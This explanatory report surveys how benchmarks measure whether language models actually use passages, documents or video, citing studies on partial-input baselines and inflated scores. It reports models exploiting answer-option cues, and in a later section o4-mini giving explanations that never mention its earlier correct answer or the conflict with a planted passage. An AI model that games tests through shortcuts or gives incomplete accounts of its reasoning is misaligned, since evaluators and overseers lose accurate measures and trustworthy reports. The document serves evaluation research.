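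A model can be wrong even when the number of effective options is low. If it gave 94% to the fog, which is a wrong answer, the warden item would still have 1.3 effective options. An evaluator should check the answer as well as the number. The probabilities need checking too, because models can be overconfident. In the work by Liusie and colleagues, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about five points, so the researchers adjusted the probabilities before using them.

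They also measured how much the passage reduces the model's uncertainty, by subtracting the entropy with the passage from the entropy without it. If the model, with the passage, gives the right answer a probability of 97% and the other options 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits for both Marram Point items. That is a reduction of 1.68 bits for the question about the warden but only 0.18 bits for the one about the birds.

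On the 50 questions where the passage most reduced the model's uncertainty, the students' scores rose by about 70 points when they got the passage. On the 50 where it reduced uncertainty least, their scores rose by 22 to 25 points, although the model's rose by only about three. People apparently needed the passage for some questions that the model could answer without it. On a small number of questions, the passage made the model less certain. The model without the passage did badly on these, and Liusie and colleagues explain that general knowledge suggested one answer while the passage supported another. Such questions test reading well, so an evaluator who deleted every question with a low or negative value on this measure would lose some of the best ones.

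### Separating finding from understanding

A model may fail on a long document because it can't find the relevant part, or because it finds it and still can't answer. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, separates these by asking the same model the same questions in four conditions:

- with no evidence
- with the full document
- with only the parts that a search system retrieves
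- with only the parts already marked as containing the answer, which Xia calls the oracle condition

The score for the full document or the search results, S_c, then goes into this formula:

(S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

S_no is the score with no evidence, and S_oracle is the score with the marked evidence alone. The result is the share of the possible benefit that the model gets. Suppose the model in the running example scores 55% with no evidence, 90% with the marked evidence, 80% with the full document and 65% with the search results. The possible benefit is 35 points. The model gains 25 of them with the full document, for a result of 0.71, but only 10 with the search results, for a result of 0.29, so the search system seems to be the main problem.

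The scores don't need a separate correction for guessing here. Xia shows that rescaling them all in the same way doesn't change the result, and correcting for guessing is a rescaling of this kind.

Plain differences can mislead without the oracle condition. In one of Xia's examples, two systems each gain 30 points from their documents, but one could have gained 40 and the other 80. The first gets 75% of the possible benefit and the second 37.5%.

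The formula is meaningless when the marked evidence doesn't raise the score, because the denominator is then zero or negative. This can happen because the model already knew the answers, or because the marked sentences leave out nearby text that a reader needs. A small positive denominator is nearly as bad. If a model scores 85% with no evidence and 87% with the marked evidence, then on 300 items a change of three answers in the full-document score changes the result by 0.5.

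Xia calculates the figure for groups of questions and averages only the groups with a positive denominator. The excluded groups include those the model could answer without any evidence, so a benchmark's average could be excellent because it leaves out the weakest questions. Xia therefore reports the number of valid groups and the ordinary scores beside the average, and warns against reading the average as a figure for the whole dataset.

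The result can also fall outside the range from zero to one. It goes above one when the full document contains helpful context that the marked parts lack, and below zero when the model does worse with the document than without it. Xia limits the values to between zero and one for some summaries but keeps the originals. This is wise because limiting the values can hide the harm a document does. For example, two groups at −0.4 and 0.8 average 0.2, but their limited values average 0.4.

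Xia tested five openly available models and found that the same evidence helped them less when it was in a long synthetic document than when it was given on its own. On two sets of questions that required combining several passages, the models did better with the full input than with the search results. A single before-and-after comparison could not have told these problems apart.

### Models of the individual answer

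Test publishers often analyse exams with item response models, which estimate the chance that a particular person gets a particular item right. In the simplest, the Rasch model, each person has an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, on the same scale:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of a right answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.

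One ability per person isn't enough for a test with several questions on each passage. Someone who knows about geese will have an advantage on every question about Marram Point, whatever their general reading ability. A common solution, the bifactor model, gives each person a separate ability for each passage. It sums this with their general ability, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

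Kim, Bolt and Wollack (2021), in *Noncompensatory MIRT For Passage-Based Tests*, proposed multiplying probabilities instead. Their model splits each item into a passage component, which is understanding the passage, and a component that doesn't involve the passage, such as knowing what a "main idea" is. A person has to succeed at both, so if the chances are 80% and 90%, the chance of a right answer is 72%. Each component has its own difficulty, so a publisher can see whether the passage or the question makes an item hard.

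Kim (2022) tried this in *Psychometric Modeling Approaches for Understanding Item Response Process*, using 2,500 students' answers to a university placement test with 36 questions on eight passages. The model fitted the answers better than the bifactor model did, after a penalty for complexity. Questions about word meanings mostly had easy passage components, while those about main ideas and inferences mostly had hard ones.

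This need not contradict the older studies, in which people could often answer main-idea and inferential questions without the passages. Every student in Kim's data had the passages, and finding the main idea by reading may require understanding the whole text, even if a guesser can often find it by picking the broadest option. A hard passage component therefore doesn't show that an item needs its passage.

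The multiplication also means that the chance of a right answer can never be higher than the chance of succeeding with the passage, so the model cannot represent a person who ignores the passage and answers correctly anyway. The migration item would appear to have a very easy passage, much like an item that asks about a plainly worded sentence. No statistical model can reliably distinguish these two items using full scores alone, so someone has to collect answers without the passages.

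The model also needs a lot of data. In Kim's simulations with four items per passage, the estimated gap between an item's two difficulties correlated with the true gap at 0.66 for 1,000 test takers and 0.91 for 2,500.

The item response model in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* does use answers given with parts of the item removed. The test takers are AI models, and the items combine text with images. The item response model has four components: a base that always counts, one for the image, one for the text, and a joint component that counts only when the test taker gets both. Each component has its own ability, difficulty and weight, which sets how much the ability matters. The model adds up the components that apply and puts the sum into the same curve as the Rasch model. A strong text component can therefore produce a right answer without the image, which Kim's model doesn't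 allow.

The models' answers alone can still mislead. If none of the models tested can read charts, they will fail a chart question with or without the chart, so the chart will look irrelevant. The researchers therefore also use the item's content and correct answer to estimate how the useful information is divided between image and text. They shift the results toward this estimate, more strongly when it is clear-cut, but the models' answers can override it.

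The fitted model then gives each item four chances of success for a model of average ability, and turns them into a profile:

| The item's answer can come from | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Either the image or the text | Lower of image-only and text-only, minus neither | 0.05 |
| Mainly the image | Image-only, minus the higher of text-only and neither | −0.20 |
| Mainly the text | Text-only, minus the higher of image-only and neither | 0.20 |
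| Only the two together | Both, minus the higher of image-only and text-only | 0.25 |

In the example, the average model has an 80% chance of answering correctly with both the text and the image, 55% with only the text, 35% with only the image and 30% with neither. "Only the two together" comes out highest, even though the model would be right more than half the time without the image, so the main category alone is not a safe reason to keep an item.

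A final step converts the four figures into shares that add up to 100%. In the example they are 24%, 19%, 28% and 29%. The shares are useful for ranking items, but they don't measure how much of the answer came from the image. Even a flawless four-option item, which goes from 25% in every other condition to 100% with both, gets a share of only 41% for needing the two together.

The researchers compared the main category with human judgements of 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, and report that their method matched these judgements better than simple score differences and several other item response models did. This is good evidence that the method can sort items by what a person needs to answer them, though a language model may need less.

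### Choosing a measure

Each item's no-passage score is usually enough to find the weak items on a single test, provided that all the items have the same number of options and enough test takers have answered them. Pyrczak's index gives the same information with chance subtracted. The score with the passage is also worth checking, since an item that nobody gets right even with the passage has a different fault.

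The best single figure for describing a whole multiple-choice benchmark is k, because it has a plain meaning and accounts for the number of options. It should be reported with a range that covers different assumptions about guessing. In the running example, reporting "between 10% and 47%" shows the uncertainty that "40%" would hide, and repeated runs may narrow the range. Accuracy on the remaining items is the figure to use for comparing how well models read.

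The uncorrected ratio works poorly for multiple-choice tests. It is reasonable for questions with free-form answers, where blind guessing gets almost nothing right, as long as the full score is well above zero.

Writers who want to improve their distractors will learn more from the effective number of options. An item with a value near two probably has two distractors that are too easy to rule out, and the probabilities show which ones. For long documents and search systems, Xia's four conditions are worth the extra work if someone has marked the evidence and it raises the score by clearly more than the margin of error.

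Item response models suit publishers with thousands of test takers, or researchers who have run many AI models on the same items with and without the passages. With three or four AI models, a table of the raw scores is just as informative and much easier to check.

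## What success without the passage does and does not prove

If a model can answer 40 of a test's 100 items without the passages, its right answers to those 40 are not evidence of reading. It is tempting to go further and say that the model didn't read the passages for those items even when it had them. The argument goes like this:

1. The model answers the item correctly without the passage.
2. So the item does not require the passage.
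3. So the model did not use the passage when it had it.

If a model answers a question correctly without the passage, and repeated runs have ruled out luck, it is mostly safe to conclude that the question doesn't require the passage. This conclusion applies only to the model tested, and it fails if that model has a fixed preference, such as always choosing fog as the cause, that happens to match the right answer.

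A model that can answer a question without the passage may still have used the passage when it was given. An adult who knows why birds fly south could pick "To find food" without reading the paragraph about Marram Point. She could also pick it because she read there that the birds leave as insects and seeds grow scarce. Her answer is the same either way, and getting it right without the paragraph would show only that she could have skipped it.

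The gap was even wider in early studies of inference datasets, because the classifier that labelled hypotheses without premises was a separate program from the models given both sentences. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that such a classifier's score shows only that the hypotheses contain clues to the labels. They argue that removing the premise from a model trained on both sentences doesn't solve the problem, because the model may behave oddly when half of its usual input is missing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also distinguishes between a cue's existence and a model's use of it. To find out whether AI judges follow a cue when they look for the error in a failed task, its researchers move the cue, leave the error in place and check whether the judge's answer changes.

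### Do models ignore what they could ignore?

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, using SNLI, the inference dataset whose hypotheses often give away their labels. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, once on the hypotheses alone and once on the hypotheses with their premises. The first version got 70% of the test labels right, and the second got 91%.

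Srikanth and Rudinger then chose 300 items that a crude method had labelled correctly. The method was either RoBERTa without the premise, or a program given both sentences that looks only at words and short phrases. They rewrote each premise so that the right label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still label it a contradiction.

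RoBERTa gave the new label most of the time:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa averaged 73%, while the word-and-phrase program got only 16%. So RoBERTa was using premises even on items it could have answered without them. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% for neutral hypotheses that became true. RoBERTa may have learned to treat the added details typical of neutral hypotheses as a sign of "neutral", even when the premise confirms them. The fall from 91% to 73% also suggests that the artifacts influenced its answers, although a few of the new labels were debatable. A second annotator, who couldn't see the intended labels, sometimes disagreed with them.

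The results were similar on 300 items from a related task, where the model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a concert is in a dark hall, learning that the windows have blackout curtains makes it less likely that the concert is at night. When Srikanth and Rudinger changed the hypothesis to say the concert was during the day, the same curtains made it more likely. RoBERTa got about 75% of these edited items right, compared with 82% on the ordinary test. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". A high score means a model might be ignoring the context, but someone still has to check whether it does.

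Elazar and colleagues checked more datasets with an easier method. They replaced each premise with a random one from another item instead of writing a new one. A hypothesis about wild pandas in China might then follow a premise about a bid for the retailer Marks & Spencer, so the model should stop treating the two as related. If a reading question is paired with a random passage, the model should say that there is no answer. The researchers call the share of answers that change "attentiveness".

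Attentiveness on MultiNLI ranged from 47% to 82% across 12 models, so even the best of them often kept calling a hypothesis true or false when the premise was about something else. On three reading datasets, attentiveness was above 95%. Yet models trained on only part of the input had done very well on those datasets too, scoring 32 to 71 points higher than always guessing the most common answer. Someone who judged from partial-input scores alone would have suspected both groups of models of ignoring part of the input, but only the MultiNLI models often did so.

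The prompt also affects a model's attentiveness. GPT-3's attentiveness on MultiNLI was 93% with instructions alone but 62% with nine worked examples, although adding examples generally made the model more accurate on the ordinary test. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have thought the examples were an improvement.

A random swap is an easy test to pass. A model that only checks whether two sentences share words could tell that a sentence about pandas is unrelated to one about Marks & Spencer. Following a carefully edited premise, as RoBERTa mostly did, is better evidence. The swap also works only if random pairs are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI because "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the 50 swapped pairs they checked. Its sentences come from photo captions, so two of them can easily seem to describe the same man.

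Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, studied a parallel problem with answer options. Language models often beat chance when they have only the options, so they may ignore the question even when they have it. To test this, they searched six sets of common-sense questions for pairs in which the right answer to each question meant the same as a wrong option for the other. They gave both questions in a pair the same two options, such as the sun and the rain. A model that ignores the questions gives the same answer to both and scores 50%.

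This produced 820 questions, which they gave to 12 openly available models. If some models had ranked high on the original questions by using shortcuts in the options, they should have dropped on the new set. The ranking hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means that about 62 stayed in the same order and four reversed.

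Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the 12 models was a "choices-only cheater". That is fair as a claim about rankings, but the ranking would also have stayed the same if all the models had used shortcuts to a similar degree, because their scores would have fallen together. This is plausible because the models that ranked highest with the questions also tended to do best without them. Comparing their scores on the two sets can't show whether it happened, because some of the original questions had as many as eight options and the new ones have two.

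### How models answer from the options alone

A model can pick the right option without seeing the question because the options are badly written, or because it can guess the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried to find out which. They gave four openly available models only the options from three well-known tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model clearly beat always choosing the most common letter. Llama 2 scored highest, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

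The researchers tested for memorisation by restoring the question and replacing the options with either four copies of the right answer or four blanks. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and none did. This does not rule out every kind of memorisation. A model that remembered the wording of the right answer, but not its letter, would fail this test and still succeed when it had the real options.

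To test whether the models could recognise a right or wrong option without seeing the others, researchers asked them to judge each one separately as true or false. On ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together. They must have been comparing the options, as someone might pick an even number because the other three are odd. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better with one ending at a time, which suggests that some endings are recognisable by their style alone.

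Finally, the researchers asked the models to write the missing question and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as simply asking for an answer. They also checked a sample of the questions Llama 2 invented for ARC. The invented question matched the meaning of the original in 42% of the 43 cases where the model answered correctly and its question made sense with the options, and in none of the cases where it answered incorrectly.

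Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on three tests. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC from the answer options alone. Reasoning raised the options-only score significantly in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, so most of the success doesn't seem to depend on long reasoning.

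The researchers sorted the strategies in 180 pieces of reasoning from three of the models. Some were shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. Others drew on real knowledge, such as rejecting an option because rabbits don't eat mice, or picking one that would be true whatever the question was. Models also guessed the question, much as Llama 2 had. On ARC, the guess matched the original question 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

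A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues checked it in three ways. The models mostly kept the same answer whether or not they wrote out their reasoning, GPT-5 could predict more than 90% of answers from the reasoning, and the reasoning mentioned cues that the researchers had planted. The researchers treat the reasoning as soft evidence, which seems right.

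One item asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine, reasoning that the rest belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out, so its choice changed as its written reasoning implied it would.

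Knowing how a model succeeded helps an item writer decide what to change. On a reading test, though, a right answer reached without the passage is not evidence of reading, even if the model cleverly reconstructed the question. The same was true of right answers from students who took the SAT without the passages.

### Cues that appear only with the passage

A no-passage score near chance also doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound. Suppose a benchmark has 200 contracts and asks of each whether the customer may cancel early. The answer is yes for half of them, so nobody can expect to beat 50% without the contracts. But if one law firm drafted all the contracts that allow early cancellation and none of the others, and its name is at the top of each, a model could score 100% by reading only the letterhead. A no-passage test can't detect this, because removing the contract also removes the firm's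 name.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme version of such a dataset by adding a code word to every premise and hypothesis in SNLI. When the premise's code word is A, B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. When it is C, the same three words mean contradiction, entailment and neutral. A third premise code word, E, completes the pattern, so that no code word by itself favours any label. A model that sees only one of the sentences can't learn anything about the label from its code word, but a model that sees both can get every label right without understanding English.

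They found a milder case in the real SNLI. BERT got 70.1% of the labels right from the hypotheses alone, and 74.6% when it also had the last noun of each premise. The extra 4.5 points amount to 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers would have counted as hard. One of these items had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera". With the noun, BERT correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction. In similar training captions, children in front of a camera were smiling.

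Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because a person wouldn't think that "camera" contradicts crying. That may be a little strict, since a person who knew the sentences described photographs might make the same guess. Either way, BERT got the item right without most of the premise, and a hypothesis-only test would not have detected this.

An evaluator can look for such cues by giving the model a small piece of the passage, such as the title or the first sentence. Raina and colleagues did something similar and found that the opening of a speech usually revealed the speaker's side. But nobody can try every piece or think of every pattern a model might learn.

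### Changing the passage

A more direct test is to change the passage so that the right answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes too. In a second version of the Marram Point paragraph, the footbridge could be intact and fog could cover the marsh. The right answer to the warden item would then change from "The footbridge was gone" to "Fog hid the marsh". A model that ignores the passage gives the same answer to both versions unless its guess happens to change, so it can get both right only by luck. With the contracts, the evaluator can rewrite the cancellation clause, leave the letterhead alone, and see which one the model's answer follows.

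Some datasets already pair original passages with altered ones. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) takes passages from SQuAD and another question set, TriviaQA, and replaces the name that answers the question with a different one. It keeps both versions of each passage and both answers, so an evaluator can count how often a model gives the new answer and how often the old one. Giving the new answer shows that the model used the passage, but not that it understood much of it, because it could have copied the name from the right sentence.

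The test is harder to interpret on items that a model can answer from memory, which are the ones evaluators most want to check. Suppose the paragraph now says that food is plentiful at Marram Point all year and that the birds go south to lay their eggs. A model that still answers "To find food" may have ignored the paragraph, or it may have read the paragraph and rejected it as false.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, show how much this matters. They used questions about news events, such as whom Joe Biden nominated to run the US health department in December 2020. They first asked each model with no passage, to find out which answers it knew. Then they gave it a passage with a false answer, in this case Julian Castro instead of Xavier Becerra. The table shows how often five models gave the false answer to questions that they had answered correctly by themselves. (The middle column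 adds the change that Lai and Huang report to the figures in the first.)

| Model | Told to give the answer it believes | Told to check the passage, then rely mainly on it | Warned that the passage may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 80% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 89% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 70% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 82% | 14% |

These figures are strong evidence that a model can use a passage even when it doesn't need it. Every model could answer the questions correctly without the passage, but on a good share of them it gave the passage's conflicting answer instead, even when instructed to say what it believed.

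A model that rarely gives the false answer in an altered passage hasn't necessarily ignored the passage. With the same passages and questions, o4-mini gave the false answer 14% of the time under one set of instructions and 82% under another. The instructions changed how much it trusted the passage, but probably not how well it could read. If a model's answer changes to match the passage, the passage almost certainly had an effect, but if the answer stays the same, the model may have read the passage and rejected it.

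Lai and Huang used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to write the passages and to judge the answers. A second model agreed with 92% of its judgements in a sample of 200, but no person checked them. They also asked each question only once without a passage, though lucky guesses should be rare when a model has to come up with a name.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) got similar results with five newer models. They took multiple-choice questions that all five reliably answered correctly on their own and paired each with a document arguing for a wrong option. On most of the question sets, the models followed the document more often than not. The exception was FaithEval, whose documents make absurd claims that the models mostly rejected. An altered passage has to be plausible, because rejecting an absurd one shows only that the model can recognize absurd claims.

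Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict, and models that did so were much more likely to keep their original answer. A model that says the document is wrong has clearly read it, but an evaluator who counted only the chosen options would record that response as a failure to use the passage.

A test can be designed so that its result doesn't depend on whether the model trusts the passage. One way is to tell the model to answer only from the passage. With that instruction, Lai and Huang's models gave the planted answer 89% to 95% of the time on events too recent to be in their training data. Another way is to change details that the model's prior knowledge doesn't cover. This is easy when a model has been getting an item right through cues in the wording, because prior knowledge can't determine whether the girl's ox was in a field or a desert.

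The kind of task also matters. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn structured data into text, which plainly required them to report what they were given. False data lowered the ratings of their texts by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, though the effect was three to four times larger when a different AI judge rated the texts.

### Looking inside the model

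Asking the model where its answer came from would be simpler. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) tests such reports with questions that four openly available models could answer from memory. After a model had answered, the researchers deleted the document or replaced it with an irrelevant one, but kept what the model had stored while processing the question and its answer. Models that had credited a false document still did so at least 98% of the time. When a model had answered with an irrelevant document present and the researchers then inserted a relevant one, the model never credited the new document.

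So the reports seem to draw on information the model stored while answering, rather than on rereading the document. That is mildly encouraging, but the stored information might only record that a relevant document was present. Other evidence suggests that models often leave things out of their explanations. Lai and Huang took 31 questions on which o4-mini had abandoned a correct answer for a planted false one, and asked it to state what it knew and compare that with the passage. It repeated the false answer on 27, and its explanations never mentioned its earlier answer or any conflict.

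Some researchers have tried to detect whether a model used the passage from its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested this with images instead of passages. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from this activity whether an answer depended on the image. On closely matched examples, where guessing would give 50%, a basic probe was right 72% of the time for a small model, Ovis2.5-2B, and 61% for a larger one, Qwen3-32B-VL. Probes that compared the two matched examples were right 92% and 77% of the time.

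Ben-Levi and colleagues had no independent record of when a model had used an image, so they labelled an answer as not relying on the image if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without it. This repeats the faulty inference described at the start of this section. If a model used an X-ray to reach a diagnosis but would have guessed the same one without it, its answer is still labelled as not relying on the image. The researchers describe the labels as a stand-in and leave tests of cause and effect to later work, so the probes can't yet show what a model did with an image.

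Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tested cause and effect. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity when a sentence was relevant to the question and its activity when the sentence was not. Adding this difference to the model's activity, or subtracting it, could switch the model between copying an answer from the sentence and recalling one from memory. With a misleading sentence in the prompt, Gemma2-2B almost never gave the true answer on one set of questions, but after the intervention it did so up to 66% of the time.

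The switch is fragile. Getting a model to ignore the sentence required a much stronger intervention than getting it to copy, worked only at one place in the prompt, and made the model's language less fluent. The effect was also much weaker in the smallest of the three models. All three had only one or two billion parameters, and the sentences were short and artificial, so the method may not work on a large model with a long contract. Farahani and colleagues also used sentences that contradicted the model's memory, so they could tell copying from recall. On an ordinary benchmark item, the passage and the model's memory usually agree, so the answer is the same whichever one the model used.

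## How far scores on current benchmarks are inflated

A score is inflated when it includes right answers that the model could have given without the passage. Without the passage, models do little better than chance on some current benchmarks, but about as well as they do with it on others.

### Long documents and retrieved text

LongBench v2 has 503 four-option questions about long documents, with a median of 54,000 words of material per question. In *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) gave five models the questions with and without the documents. GPT-4o, the best of the five, got 50.1% with them and 33.1% without. The other four got between 25.8% and 30.0% without them, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's score without the documents, corrected for guessing, implies that it could answer about 11% of the questions from memory or cues.

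The average hides large differences between kinds of material. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| Material | Questions | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 175 | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Several documents | 125 | 44.0% | 25.6% |
| Manuals, word lists and labelled examples | 81 | 58.0% | 32.1% |
| Chat histories | 39 | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Code repositories | 50 | 56.0% | 34.0% |
| Tables and knowledge graphs | 33 | 51.5% | 18.2% |

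On questions about a single document, GPT-4o beat chance by 24 points with the document and by 15 points without it. A smaller model, GLM-4-9B, got 30.9% of these questions right with or without the document. Bai and colleagues think the models had probably seen some of the documents, novels and code repositories in training. The evidence for code is thin, because GPT-4o's score of 34.0% is based on only 50 questions and has a margin of error of 13 points.

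The no-document scores for tables and knowledge graphs are suspiciously low. GLM-4-Plus got only two of the 33 questions right, when guessing would give about eight. Bai and colleagues had disguised the names in the knowledge graphs so that models couldn't recall the answers, but that should lower scores only to chance. The models probably refused some questions or gave unusable answers, so the overall no-document scores may be a little too low.

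A famous novel makes a weak test passage because a model may be able to answer questions about it from training data alone. That data may include the book itself, along with reviews, plot summaries and study guides that cover likely test questions, such as who the murderer was and why. An encyclopedia page has the same weakness, since many other pages repeat its facts. A company's lease is much less likely to be discussed elsewhere. The question writers for LongBench v2 chose documents they had read or used themselves, including novels and textbooks, which must have favoured published texts. Bai and colleagues checked 70 of the questions and found that 67 could not be answered by searching Google for 15 minutes. But a model trained on a novel may have learned details that such a search would miss.

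Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, found signs of the same problem in systems that search a collection of texts before answering. They looked at questions where the search had missed at least one needed source. They prompted the models to answer only from the supplied text or decline. On Wikipedia paragraphs and computer science papers, both widely available online, the models still got 35% to 71% of these questions right. On pages from PubLayNet, a less familiar collection of scientific documents, they got none right.

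That contrast is probably exaggerated. For many of the Wikipedia questions, the search found one of the two paragraphs needed, and a model can sometimes work out the answer from that one alone. The zero also seems to come from very few questions, because the search missed the right page for only about six of the 65 text questions on PubLayNet.

Some researchers use documents that are too new for the models to have read. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes 103 questions about 30 research preprints from December 2024 or later. The method works until developers train new models on text from that period.

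LongBench v2 is still in use. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) reports scores of 59.8% to 67.5% on its multi-document questions for four recent models, including GPT-5.4, working in teams of agents. GPT-4o did no better than chance on those questions without the documents, so they were a sound test for the models of 2024. The no-document scores published with the benchmark can't show whether the questions are still a sound test for newer models.

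Xia observes that other long-document benchmarks generally don't measure a model's score with no evidence alongside its scores with the full document and with search results. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared four earlier benchmarks that use natural documents and found that none removed questions a model could answer from prior knowledge.

### Video

The evidence for video is much more thorough. Song and colleagues found 605 video benchmarks from the past five years, 342 of them with public data, and audited the 115 that were multiple-choice, in English and answerable without sound. They attacked each benchmark at five levels, giving the attacking models more information each time:

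| Level | What the attacker gets | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options, or the commonest position of the right answer | 17 |
| Text | The question as well | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |

The other 38 benchmarks survived every level. Song and colleagues define a benchmark's exploitability at a given level as

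exploitability = highest score by any attacker so far − chance level

A benchmark counts as broken when the best attacker scores within five points of a reference score, usually that of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames in the right order. For example, if chance is 25% and the best attacker scores 60% without the video, the exploitability is the difference, 35 points. The benchmark is broken if the reference score is 64%, but not if it is 80%.

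Thirty-five benchmarks proved flawed because models could answer questions without seeing any video frames. On ExAct, which asks for the expert comment that fits a clip of someone practising a skill, Claude Opus 5 got 240 of 300 questions right from the options alone. In one of these questions, the correct option refers to "the participant" and gives no reason, while the other four refer to "the player" and give a reason for their advice.

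One MMR-V question asks for a suitable title for a video. Ten of the eleven options are general phrases about ratings, technology and office life, while the correct one names the television series *Black Mirror*. Both models that answered without the video chose the correct title.

TimeScope uses the same question, options and answer for an hour-long video and a three-minute one, so an attacker that has the answer to one can copy it to the other. Models don't normally get the answers to other test questions, so the five breaks at the pool level are mainly a warning about what a model could learn from similar training data.

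#### What a break means

A benchmark can break because its questions are easy to answer without the video, or because the reference model can barely answer them with it. If that model scores within five points of chance, guessing is enough to break the benchmark. Song and colleagues say that breaks at the option level are especially common where the reference score is close to chance, so some of those 17 benchmarks may be sound but too hard.

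A benchmark can also survive the first three levels and still have many weak questions. The last column of this table corrects the no-video score for guessing:

| Benchmark | Subject | Chance | No video | 32 frames | Answerable without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAU-Bench | Abnormal events | 25% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 95% |
| GUI-World | Computer screens | 25% | 81.0% | 92.0% | 75% |
| Video-MME | General | 25% | 56.7% | 80.0% | 42% |
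| VNBench | Details planted in videos | 25% | 26.0% | 73.9% | 1% |

The video adds 23 points on Video-MME, far more than the five-point margin, but a model can answer about two in five questions without the video. The count of 35 therefore understates how many benchmarks have inflated scores. Stronger attackers could also raise the count by breaking more benchmarks.

The 42 breaks at the frame and order levels are a different matter. A caption describes what is in the video, so a model that needs captions does need the video's content. These results show that a benchmark requires less watching than its makers may claim. Shuffling the frames left a median of 96% of the full-video accuracy on the 51 benchmarks with complete tests at that level, and a tenth of the video left 78%. (Both figures include lucky guesses.)

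#### Newer benchmarks break more easily

Five of the 26 benchmarks released through 2024 (19%) broke before any frame was shown, as did 30 of the 89 released in 2025 and 2026 (34%). About 15% of the benchmarks in each period broke at the option level. The whole increase came from the text and pool levels, where one of the older benchmarks and 17 of the newer ones broke.

Song and colleagues' explanation is that recent benchmark makers use language models to write or polish the questions and answers. This can make it possible to work out an answer from the text, and may also leave patterns in the options. The explanation is plausible because the labels of inference hypotheses could also be guessed from the hypotheses more often when language models wrote them than when people did. But the release dates alone can't confirm it.

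The rise is also less certain than it looks. If three more of the older benchmarks had been broken, their share would have been 31%. The median gain over chance without the video did not increase steadily either. It was 14 points for benchmarks released in 2023, 8 for 2024, 21 for 2025 and 13 for 2026.

### When writers intended the questions to need the video

*DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about questions written by language models. It has 2,023 multiple-choice questions made from 56 training videos for people who care for someone with dementia. A language model wrote the questions from a written record of each clip. GPT-4o tried every question five times each with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and frames in order. The researchers labelled each question by the least visual information GPT-4o needed to get it right all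 five times.

Of the questions, 77.7% were meant to require the video's frames in order, but only 34.8% did. As a control, 12.4% were meant to be answerable without the video, but 49.8% were. Sheikholeslami and colleagues explain that a question written from a text description of events tends to be answerable from text. Many benchmark makers write questions this way.

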